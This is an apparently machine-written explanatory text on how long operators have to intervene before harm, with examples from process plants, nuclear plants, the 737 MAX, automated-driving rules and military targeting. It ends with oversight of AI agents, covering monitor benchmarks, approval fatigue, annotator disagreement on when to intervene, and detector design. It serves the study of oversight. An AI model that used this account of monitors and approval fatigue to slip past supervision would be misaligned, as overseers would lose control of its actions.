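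If the operator turns the valve the wrong way and increases the flow by half, the tank overflows at about minute 50 and the chance of being late rises to 24 per cent. A quick partial action is therefore useful only if the operator is very unlikely to make things worse. If the action is also easy to reverse, the operator can take it before knowing whether the alarm is real.

In severe nuclear accidents, the order of actions also affects the time available. Suh, Kim and Park (2020), in *Time uncertainty analysis method for level 2 human reliability analysis*, studied a Korean reactor that has lost its cooling water and needs portable pumps. If the pumps have not arrived yet, the emergency team may lower the reactor's pressure first instead of waiting. The time until the reactor vessel fails depends on which action the team takes and when water starts to flow.

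Suh and colleagues got the time available from simulations of the accident. The time required was the sum of the times to decide, carry out the action, transport the pumps and verify that the action had worked. No exact formula exists for the sum of several lognormal times, so they drew random values for each step and added them. They reported that their results for portable equipment were more realistic than those from existing methods.

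Chang suggests that dynamic methods may suit cases where operators change the time available. These methods simulate the crew and the plant together, so each action affects what happens next. Park and colleagues describe HUNTER, a program that links a model of operators following procedures to a plant simulator. The simulation still needs realistic times for each step, including the slow ones.

### When slow crews stay slow

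The simple calculation treats the time required and the time available as independent, but a severe fault may lengthen the time required and shorten the time available. A large leak, for example, fills a tank faster and sets off more alarms for the crew to sort through. In the tank example with an uncertain time available, 6.2 per cent of interventions are late if the two times are independent. A correlation of −0.5 between their logarithms raises this to 8.7 per cent, while a correlation of +0.5 lowers it to 3.6 per cent. The correlation could be positive if crews take longer when they can see that they have plenty of time.

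A crew that finishes one action slowly has less time for the next. Suppose a crew has 36 minutes for two actions, each of which is equally likely to take 10 or 20 minutes. A crew that is slow at both needs 40 minutes and will be late. This happens to 25 per cent of crews if their speeds at the two actions are independent, and to 50 per cent if the same crews are always slow. An analyst who subtracts only the average time for the first action, 15 minutes, would wrongly conclude that no crew will be late, because 21 minutes remain for the second.

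### How little is known about the slowest crews

The chance of being late depends mostly on the slowest few per cent of crews, and studies rarely include enough crews to measure them. If 14 crews practised the tank fault in a simulator and the true chance of being late was 5.4 per cent, there would be a 46 per cent chance that all 14 were in time. That result would not show that the alarm gives enough warning, because it is consistent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true chance of being late of up to 19 per cent. To show at the same confidence level that fewer than 1 per cent of crews are late, a study would need 299 crews, all of them in time.

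Analysts therefore fit a curve to the times they have and use it to estimate the missing ones. For the tank, a Weibull distribution with the same median and 95th percentile as the lognormal gives almost the same chance of being late when 35 minutes are available, 5.6 per cent. With 72 minutes available, the lognormal gives 0.37 per cent and the Weibull 0.05 per cent. Few simulator studies could show which estimate is right.

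When analysts use operators' time estimates, the calculated chance of being late depends on what the operators mean by a slow crew. In an example from NRC, setting up a portable generator takes 30 minutes, or 40 with less experienced staff. NRC treats 40 minutes as the 95th percentile. If 45 minutes are available, a lognormal distribution with a median of 30 minutes and that 95th percentile gives a 1 per cent chance of being late. If only 80 per cent of crews finish within 40 minutes, the chance is 12 per cent. Operators may not have considered which of the two they meant, so NRC advises analysts to ask what share of crews would finish by each time.

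More data on how the time required varies may help. The NRC's human performance database has two tables of such data, but they hold only a small part of what the agency has collected.

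## Response times fixed in rules, and automatic fallback

Studies rarely show how long the slowest crews take to respond, but regulators and standards bodies still have to decide how far a plant or vehicle may rely on its crew. They often do this by fixing a period during which automatic systems must keep the process safe. Until it ends, designers may not count on any human action, or may count only on a simple one.

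### Why rules fix a time

The alternative to a fixed response time is to estimate how long operators need for each action. The designers of a new plant have never seen a crew run it, and their company saves money if a short estimate lets it leave out an automatic system. With a fixed figure, the regulator doesn't have to argue about every estimate.

A rule that sets a response time does not fix the chance of being late. EEMUA 191 is the guideline that the xylene column's alarms failed to meet. Its 2007 edition, which Akintoye and Harrow cite, recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. EEMUA, an association of companies that use engineering equipment, has since published newer editions. For the crews in the storage tank example, 8.5 per cent of interventions would be late if the alarm left 30 minutes, and 22 per cent if it left 20 minutes.

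When a time limit starts matters as much as how long it is. The tank's alarm sounds 20 minutes after the valve sticks. If a rule allowed 30 minutes from the fault instead of from the alarm, the crew would have only 10 minutes after the alarm, and 61 per cent of crews would be late.

### Nuclear plants

N660, an American standard still in draft in the early 1980s, set out how a designer should decide whether to assign an action to an operator or an automatic system. *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, 1984) describes the procedure. The designer works out the time between the first alarm and the last moment when the action would still be effective. If that time fails either of two time tests, the designer has to automate the action.

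The draft allowed operators more time in rarer and more severe accidents, because they would be under greater stress and know the procedures less well. It allowed the least time for events expected every year. The times for the middle category were rough interpolations between the two extremes.

Kozinsky and colleagues considered this approach inadequate because it treated reliability as a function of time alone. They argued that people may be certain to fail if they have too little time, but can still fail when they have enough. They proposed a computer simulation to predict the distribution of times for completing an action correctly. Its predictions broadly agreed with records of one kind of relief-valve failure, but this is limited evidence, and they called for more tests.

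The NRC now reviews each action separately. Its plan for reviewers, *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), does not exempt any operator action from evaluation just because plenty of time is available. An applicant has to show that the time available exceeds the time required, test the estimate with crews, and monitor whether operators can still meet it years later. Someone other than the people who made the estimate should check it at the preliminary stage. If the spare time is less than 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely.

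One way to justify the spare time is to make it as long as the slowest recovery from any single credible mistake. If an action takes 12 minutes and the worst such mistake takes another 8 to recover from, the crew needs 20 minutes. Unlike a fixed percentage, this margin depends on the action, but it doesn't allow for a second mistake.

Applicants may take times for individual steps from ANSI/ANS 58.8, the American standard on operator response times. But the NRC warns that these times were validated with analogue controls, so they may be wrong for a digital control room. If operators can't complete an action in time, the NRC tells applicants to consider automating it.

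Regulators in Germany and Britain expect a nuclear plant's automatic systems to cope without operator help for about 30 minutes after an accident begins. Operators may act sooner, but the safety case shouldn't depend on it.

### The times compared

The equivalent times for vehicles are measured in seconds. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep their lane and speed without supervision, and requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds for its driver to respond before it begins to stop. Under long-standing US guidance on testing autopilot failures, the test pilot is to wait 3 seconds after recognising a failure in cruise, and 1 second in manoeuvring flight, before starting to recover.

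| Rule | Time | Clock starts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA 191, process plants | 20–30 minutes | At the alarm | Industry practice |
| German and British nuclear plants | About 30 minutes | At the accident, or when protection is first needed | Cautious convention |
| US nuclear plants | No single value | At the first cue | Analysis of each action, tested with crews |
| UN Regulation No. 157, cars | At least 10 seconds | At the request to take over | Agreement between governments |
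| Autopilot failure tests, airliners | 3 seconds or 1 second | When the pilot recognises the failure | Convention for test flights |

These response times can't be ranked by how cautious they are, because they have different uses. A designer who must assume that operators take no action for 30 minutes has to provide more automatic protection. An aircraft designer who assumes that pilots act 3 seconds after recognising a failure can provide less automatic protection than one who assumes 10 seconds. In a car, a longer wait before the automatic fallback gives the driver more time to take over, but it also means that a system that has requested a takeover keeps driving for longer.

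The aviation figure also covers only the time after the pilot has recognised the failure. It excludes the time needed to notice the cue and work out what it means, which is the part of the engagement that varies most.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. To do this, it turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors. A pilot could stop it with a thumb switch that moved the stabiliser back, but if the sensor still showed too steep an angle, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

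In its safety assessment, Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Boeing assumed pilots would notice the movement, pull back on the control column and correct the stabiliser with the thumb switch. If the movement continued, they would cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, following an existing emergency procedure. Boeing reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would restore the balance after each.

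An internal Boeing document that a US House committee cited in 2020 gave a typical reaction time of about 4 seconds. It also recorded that a reaction slower than 10 seconds had proved catastrophic in a simulator, because the pilot couldn't stop the aircraft from going too fast. The assessment therefore left a margin of about 6 seconds beyond the typical reaction time. MCAS turns the stabiliser by 1.1 degrees in 4 seconds and completes the full 2.5 degrees in 10. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so crews who didn't know the system existed had to identify a fault in it.

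The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing's simulator tests for the assessment hadn't included the faulty sensor that might activate MCAS. Boeing had only made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The test pilots therefore dealt with that movement without the other warnings that a false sensor reading sets off.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with an angle sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, a warning of an approaching stall. Messages showed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began moving the stabiliser. The captain moved it back more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after take-off,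 killing all 189 people on board.

The evening before Lion Air 610, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They cut the power to the stabiliser's motor after several activations and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. Lion Air 610's captain also countered each activation for a while, so the crew's first effective action probably wasn't late. But the cause remained and the deviation returned every few seconds, so the process never became stable. An assumed reaction time of any length doesn't describe a fault that keeps recurring.

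Before the second accident, on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about the system and reminded pilots of the procedure. Soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa, another false reading triggered MCAS, and the crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor about 35 seconds after the first activation. But the stabiliser was still well out of balance and the engines were still at take-off power. As the aircraft sped up, the force of the air made the stabiliser's manual wheel too hard to turn. The crew apparently restored power to the motor to use the thumb switch. MCAS then activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

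The crew had taken the prescribed action, but by then it was no longer enough. Reducing engine power earlier would have kept the wheel easier to turn, so the time available for the procedure depended on the crew also remembering to reduce power while the column was shaking.

The Indonesian investigators concluded in 2019 that the assumptions about the pilots had followed industry guidelines but were wrong. That September, the US safety board made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It asked that safety assessments consider the effect of every alert a failure can set off, in the 737 MAX and other airliners. It also asked the FAA to work with human performance specialists on methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and to set standards for displays that help a crew see which problem to deal with first.

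The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and can move the stabiliser only as far as a pilot can counteract by pulling on the column. Pilots also have to train for the fault in a simulator. With these changes, the aircraft depends much less on pilots reacting within seconds.

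Changing the general method has taken longer. A US law passed in December 2020 ordered the FAA to carry out some of the board's recommendations and to stop approving new airliners after 2022 unless their alerts helped crews set priorities. Congress later exempted two more versions of the MAX but required extra safety features across the MAX family. The FAA updated its rules on system safety assessments in 2024, but these assessments still have to rely on assumptions about pilots. A better check would be to test ordinary airline crews on the actual failure, with all its alarms, without telling them what to expect.

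### When the driver does not respond

If the driver ignores a request to take over, Regulation No. 157 requires the car to stop by itself, in a "minimum-risk manoeuvre". The regulation applies at speeds up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The table shows what happens at 130 km/h, with calculated distances, if the car begins to stop as early as the regulation allows.

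| Time after the request | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Asks the driver to take over and turns off films or games on its screens | 0 m |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger | 144 m |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Switches on the hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared | 361 m |
| 19 seconds | Comes to a halt | 524 m |

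The driver can take over until the car has stopped. The system then switches itself off, and the car will not move again without manual input. The driver can't reactivate the system without restarting the engine, which prevents them from ignoring one request after another.

For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, that means at least 19 seconds and 524 metres beforehand. The general condition is

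warning time ≥ waiting time + time the fallback needs to stop the process.

Ten seconds is longer than almost all drivers took in the simulator emergencies described earlier. The slowest driver in a routine handover took 25.7 seconds, and a driver that slow would find the car already stopped. The regulation sets no upper limit on the wait, so a manufacturer could allow more time wherever the car can drive safely for longer.

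The car can't always wait for the driver to respond. At 130 km/h, it will reach a barrier 200 metres away in 5.5 seconds. United Nations rules therefore require the system to keep driving after it has signalled the driver to take over, which includes stopping for obstacles. If braking at 5 metres per second squared would no longer prevent a collision, the car has to brake as hard as necessary or, where that is at least as safe, steer around the obstacle. At 130 km/h, the car reaches that point 130 metres before a stationary barrier. The system is designed to do this without the driver's help, although the driver may intervene.

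The system must also detect when the driver can't respond. It checks for at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the past 30 seconds. If it finds fewer, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it prompts the driver to take over. A driver who lost consciousness immediately after showing these signs could travel for 30 + 15 + 10 + 9 = 64 seconds, or about 2.1 kilometres, before the car stopped, which is acceptable only because the car can still drive itself.

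The regulation lets the car begin to stop at once after a severe failure, but allows that the car may no longer meet all the other requirements. A fallback that shares brakes, power or sensors with the failed system may fail with it.

### The UN rules of 2026

Regulation No. 157 has applied since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*. It is written for vehicles with somebody in the driver's seat. On 24 June 2026, the same UN forum adopted the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports.

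The Emirati news agency WAM reports in *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the new rules judge a vehicle mainly by its performance, which must match or exceed a competent human driver's. Manufacturers have to support their claims with simulations, track tests and road trials, then monitor how the vehicles perform in use. The rules don't cover systems that only assist a driver. Takeover time doesn't apply to cars with no steering wheel, so when one can't continue, safety depends entirely on what the vehicle does.

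The forum was still adjusting its wording on fallback shortly before the vote. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/137 (UNR)* (May 2026) replaces "minimal risk manoeuvre" in part of one table with a phrase about fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". The newer term describes the state the vehicle should end up in instead of the manoeuvre that gets it there.

Reports disagree about when the new regulation, No. 185, takes effect. WAM gives a date about a month after adoption. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, quotes the secretary of the responsible working party, who expected January 2027. The later date is more plausible for the version that lets countries accept one another's approvals, since Regulation No. 157 took seven months to enter into force after adoption.

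The forum also amended about 90 older regulations to clarify how they apply to automated vehicles. A Council of the EU document lists No. 157 among those up for amendment at the meeting.

### How long the fallback should wait

The operator's time ends at the fallback's own latest effective action. In the tank example, an automatic valve at the same place upstream would have to close by minute 55, so the operator would have as long as before and 5.4 per cent of crews would still be late. If the automatic valve failed one time in ten, independently of the crew, the tank would overflow about once in 370 years instead of once in 37.

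Designers might prefer to close the valve earlier, in case they have overestimated the time to overflow. If it closed at minute 40 instead of minute 55, it would act before 22 per cent of crews had finished, rather than 5.4 per cent. It would shut down the flow about once in 9 years, often when a crew was about to solve the problem by a cheaper method. Because an overflow costs $10 million and a shutdown $200,000, the extra 15 minutes of safety margin are worth an additional shutdown every decade or so.

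The calculation fails if one fault stops both the operator and the fallback from acting. At the Buncefield oil depot in England in 2005, a stuck level gauge prevented the high-level alarm from sounding as a tank filled. A separate switch should then have cut off the flow but didn't, as Akintoye and Harrow describe. The tank overflowed and the fuel exploded. The alarm and the switch were meant to be independent, but the operators had no cue that the switch was the only protection left.

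### When the automatic action is dangerous

Stopping removes the danger only if the stopped process is safe. Immediately after shutdown, a nuclear reactor still produces about 6 or 7 per cent of the heat it produces at full power, so it needs cooling for a long time. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle, like the taxis that held up emergency crews during San Francisco's power cut.

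The UN regulation allows for this by having the car choose the least risky place to stop, such as a hard shoulder. Reaching the shoulder may require a lane change, which has its own risks. The car normally has to wait 3 seconds after the manoeuvre begins before starting to change lanes. During the manoeuvre, it may force an approaching vehicle to brake at up to 3.7 metres per second squared, compared with 3.0 for an ordinary lane change. If it can't change lanes, it stops where it is.

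An automatic stop can also be based on a wrong assessment of the situation. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over usually reduces risk, but here it was safer for the car to stay where it had stopped, as a person looking at the scene would have known.

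MCAS was also an automatic protection, meant to make the aircraft handle predictably at steep angles, and it responded as designed to the reading it received. An automatic action therefore needs its own hazard analysis, covering what happens if it is triggered when nothing is wrong, triggered twice, or triggered by a false measurement.

### Who should have the last word

People can notice things that the machine's designers didn't foresee. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight survived because they could cut off a system that was acting on wrong information. The UN regulation likewise lets drivers override the system at any time. Overrides also let people learn that an automatic action is often wrong, since nobody would discover that a stop was needless if the machine just repeated it.

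There are strong reasons to limit human control. A driver may override a correct action by mistake or in panic, or may be asleep when the action is needed. In 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 deliberately set the autopilot to descend into the Alps, killing 150 people. An automatic system that kept the aircraft clear of terrain could have prevented this, though it would have needed reliable terrain data and protection against being switched off.

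Some American F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind, meant for pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness. It waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. It rarely interferes with normal flying because it waits so long. The pilot can still override it. This works because the aircraft can calculate fairly well the last moment at which it can recover. A car can't calculate that moment as precisely when it depends on what a pedestrian will do.

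Whether a human override is worth having depends on how often the human and the automation are each wrong, and how much harm their mistakes do. In an invented example, an emergency brake activates 100 times, 95 of them correctly. Drivers who can cancel it stop 4 of the 5 false activations but also 2 of the 95 correct ones. If a missed emergency is ten times as harmful as a needless stop, the override prevents 4 units of harm and adds 20. If the brake were wrong 40 times in 100, the same drivers would cancel 32 false activations and about one correct one, and the override would be worth having. An override can therefore stop being worth having as the automation improves.

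If a person needs 6 seconds to judge whether an action is right and the harm is 2 seconds away, a decision to override the action will mostly be a guess. The person may be able to judge well enough before the action becomes urgent, for instance by choosing when the protection should be armed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses the same problem in general terms. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, and ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene, or to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

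Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no response time. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so the provider and the organisation using the system have to work out how quickly somebody must be able to act. A stop button may satisfy the article but be useless if the harm occurs before anyone can press it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which makes errors less likely but slows the response.

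Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. A later law moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that this law had taken effect (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). Cars and aircraft stay mainly under their own safety laws.

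In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin argues that such laws require somebody to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. If people can't reliably perform the task, an organisation that assigns it to them is almost bound to break its duty, and the operator then takes the blame for a fault in the design. Htin cites a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme.

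Courts could ask whether an organisation had skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Htin proposes that they find an organisation negligent if it puts a person in charge without designing the work around human abilities, or without training that person for the system's failures. The developer would have to show that a human could oversee the product. An organisation could make this standard more concrete by stating the time to harm, testing how long its staff take to intervene, and showing what happens automatically if they are late. Article 14 doesn't require this information, but without it, it is hard to see how anyone could show that oversight of a fast process is effective.

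### Five seconds before a lethal decision

The AI Act doesn't apply to military systems. US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't set a time for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, proposes that at least five seconds should pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack.

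The proposal covers decisions about people and about platforms such as ships and vehicles. It excludes systems that shoot down incoming rockets and shells, because such systems may have only milliseconds to respond. Commanders could also waive the delay when they had an operational need.

Five seconds lies between the lower and upper limits that Viteznik takes from earlier research. The lower limit comes from studies of drivers resuming control. She writes that people can't build even a basic understanding of a situation in less than about 3 seconds, and that more time helps until about 7 seconds. For the upper limit, she cites research on identifying friends and enemies in combat, which found that identification was much worse when positions were about 10 seconds out of date.

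The driving evidence is a weak basis for this number. A driver has to look at a road and choose a lane, while an officer may have to check whether a radio signal really comes from the ship in a satellite image. Even among drivers, about one in 20 needs more than 5.4 seconds just to act, according to the rough estimate from published takeover times. The combat research concerned old information, not time spent thinking about current information.

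Viteznik herself raises the objection that an opponent whose weapons fire without a delay would gain an advantage. She answers that American forces already work with slow and interrupted communications, and that some fast air-defence systems leave a few seconds for supervision. She also accepts that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had almost 10 seconds, which wasn't enough. She writes that a five-second minimum wouldn't have solved that problem but could make a solution possible.

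An officer could also wait out a required delay and approve the attack without checking anything. If recommendations arrived at 12 a minute, giving each one five seconds of attention would take up all of one officer's time, and the delays would overlap unless the rule required a separate review of every target. If waivers were frequent, the minimum delay could end up applying mainly to attacks that weren't urgent.

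The proposal would still prevent the clearest failure, in which a person formally approves an attack without time to read the recommendation. The armed forces could test how much more it would achieve by giving trained officers realistic recommendations, some of them wrong, and measuring how many errors they catch in 1, 5, 10 and 30 seconds. If officers with five seconds caught hardly more errors than officers with one, the minimum would give legal cover to decisions the machine was still making.

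## Intervening in AI agents that act through software

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, which it uses to run commands, edit files or send messages. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete old test records from an online shop's database, and it mistakes the live database for the test copy. A person has to notice the mistake and stop the agent before it deletes the customers' orders. The basic condition still applies, but the harm may follow the mistake within seconds, and stopping the agent afterwards doesn't bring the orders back.

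### How the timeline changes

An agent works in turns. A turn begins when the user sends a request and ends when the agent hands control back. In between, the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses the next one.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, a programming agent, from the first week of June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds and the median number of tool calls was 4, which suggests roughly one action every 16 seconds. Some turns move faster. In one that they show in detail, the agent kept hitting errors and retrying. The model took 4 to 12 seconds to choose each action shown, and most of the actions finished in less than a tenth of a second.

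An engineer can estimate when a tank's rising level will reach its limit by dividing the remaining distance by the rate. A shop's database has no comparable variable, because it looks normal until an agent runs the delete command, and then the harm is complete. The time to harm depends on how many actions separate the agent's mistake from the action that nobody can undo, and that number is usually known only afterwards.

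*PASTABench* (2026), a test for programs that monitor agents, measures time in rounds. For each recorded run, a language model, GPT-4o, marks the first clear sign of risk and the round in which irreversible harm occurs. GPT-4o was instructed to avoid hindsight, but it had the whole run to judge from. An intervention is on time if it comes between the first sign and the last round before the harm. Two rounds could give a person several minutes or only a few seconds, so the score doesn't show whether a human could have responded.

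The table applies the general terms to the shop.

| Interval | What happens |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | The agent has chosen the wrong database, but its name hasn't yet appeared where the user is looking |
| Engagement time | The user reads the name, realises that it is the live database and presses stop |
| Arrest time | Commands that are already running finish or shut down, as do any other agents that this one started |
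| Stabilisation time | The user revokes the agent's access, restores the orders from a backup and checks the other systems that use the database |

Pressing a stop button, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives as one way to intervene, is only part of an intervention. Stopping an agent halfway through a change to a shop's database can leave some tables in the old format and others in the new one, so the shop may not work until somebody finishes or reverses the change. A backup restores only the orders placed before the shop made it.

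### Approving actions or interrupting them

A user can approve each action before the agent carries it out, or let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. If the agent waits for approval, the user can't be too late. In the NRC's method, *P*t is then zero, which leaves only *P*c, the chance that the user approves an action they should have refused. A user who relies on interruption can misjudge an action or respond too late.

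Requiring approval can also fail to stop harmful actions, because the requests are frequent and mostly harmless. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 per cent of these requests and stop paying close attention over time. Most of the actions may deserve approval, so the high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But they may miss the few requests they should refuse, because people tend to miss rare targets.

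The user also has to understand the request. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, point out that people and machines may make decisions at very different rates. In their hypothetical air traffic control example, a recommendation may take the controller too long to understand, so the controller ignores it or accepts it without understanding it. A user may do the same with a long command in an unfamiliar programming language.

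### How Claude Code users supervise

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. The figures in the table come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for any approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
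| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more sceptical and wrote that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the data, because the interruption rate almost doubles but experienced users still leave about 91 per cent of turns alone. The study can't show how many of those turns they were watching.

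Users also often interrupted agents for reasons other than preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in 32 per cent of cases. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The agent can also stop to ask a question, which gives the user a cue before the agent acts. Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments.

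The study has other limits. It covers one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for programming, where they can test the results before releasing them. A Claude model classified the reasons for interrupting, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may always have differed from those who leave after ten.

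The study doesn't measure engagement time either. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so a user who waits until the agent finishes to check its work will usually find a mistake within a minute or so. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, before falling somewhat. Few people are likely to watch every action for that long.

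*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures interventions by how far into the task they occur and whether the user returns control to the agent. Control counts as returned if the agent takes at least one more action after the intervention. A further action, like a hand on the steering wheel in a driving experiment, is easy to record but doesn't show that the problem is over.

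### Whether people agree on when to step in

Training or testing an automatic monitor requires examples of the right moment to intervene. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, asked three people to mark these moments in a recorded run of 56 actions, in which a Claude agent fixed a bug in an astronomy program after a long struggle. The annotators worked separately with the same instructions, including that interventions should be the exception. They could mark an action as a moment for the agent to pause, reflect on its approach or clarify what it didn't understand.

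The three annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. No action had marks from all three, six had marks from two, and 17 had a mark from only one.

Simple percentages hide this disagreement because most actions had no mark. The two annotators who agreed best made the same choice on 48 of the 56 actions, or 86 per cent, but on 45 of those neither had marked anything. If they had placed their 8 and 6 marks at random, they would still have agreed 78 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

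κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.857 − 0.781) ÷ (1 − 0.781) = 0.35.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The other two pairs scored 0.09 and −0.18. For all three annotators together, Modgil used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (0.2738 ÷ 0.2874) = 0.047.

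Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement on the kind of intervention was also poor, with an alpha of 0.23 for "reflect" and −0.11 for "clarify". One annotator never used "pause", so that category gave no useful information.

Modgil concludes that the timing of interventions is too subjective to treat one person's marks as the correct answer. Three people and one run are little evidence for such a general claim, as Modgil partly acknowledges. The instructions may also have been unclear. One annotator first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, and Modgil discarded that attempt and asked the annotator to try again with clearer guidance.

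The measure is also stricter than an intervention needs to be. If one person marks action 43 and another marks action 44, this counts as disagreement, although they may be only seconds apart. When harm is approaching, any moment before the latest effective action is soon enough. This run had no such deadline because the agent was only struggling with a bug, so the annotators had to judge when advice would be useful, and reasonable people can disagree about that.

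People may agree much better on whether to intervene at all. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), two annotators judged 60 runs and reached a kappa of 0.97. One of them also reached 0.90 against a set of fixed rules. However, one annotator could see run names that contained the correct answer, but reported not noticing. In a separate blind test, agreement with the rules was 0.79, which rose to 0.92 after the researchers corrected three wrong key presses.

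Modgil also compared four kinds of automatic detector with one annotator's marks:

- A program modelled the frustration a human developer would feel in the agent's place and raised an alarm above a fixed level.
- A second detector combined this modelled state with patterns such as repeated commands.
- A third searched the agent's written reasoning for telling phrases.
- A language model judged each action using the annotators' instructions.

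None of them reliably found the moments the annotator had marked. In five runs, the simple frustration alarm was active for between 39 and 80 per cent of all actions, because once it started it hardly ever stopped. Modgil first attributed this to the agents never recovering from their difficulties, but later published a correction. The program had no rule for lowering the frustration level in response to progress, and a timing fault stopped it from fading. Unlike the running total in a CUSUM test, which falls when readings look normal, the frustration level could only rise. The alarm rates are still correct, but they result from the detector's bad design and are little evidence of how agents behave.

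The language models did no better. The smallest, gpt-5.4-mini, never recommended intervening, while larger models flagged up to 32 per cent of actions for a given kind of intervention. Modgil scored them by F1, which is 1 if a detector finds every marked moment and raises no false alarms. Excluding cases with no correct alarm, the scores in the results table range from 0.09 to 0.22, although the abstract gives a range up to 0.40. The scores were also unstable. One Claude setup scored 0.55 in an early test and 0.22 when Modgil repeated it. Since the other two annotators would have marked different actions, a low score could result from a poor detector or from unreliable marks.

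*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) replaces the annotators' question with a more definite one, whether stepping in now would make the agent more likely to complete its task than leaving it alone. The possible labels are to let the agent continue, to redirect it, or to halt it because it needs information or permission that only the user can give. However, the labels come from another language model, GPT-5.5, which, unlike a person supervising a live agent, could see how each run continued. An agent can also complete its task and still cause harm, as the shop's agent would if it deleted the live orders and then finished tidying the test records.

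### Where an agent should pause

If an agent pauses before every irreversible action, no one has to judge when a run starts to look wrong, because the type of action determines when the agent pauses. A hypothetical example shows why such pauses are necessary and what drawbacks they have.

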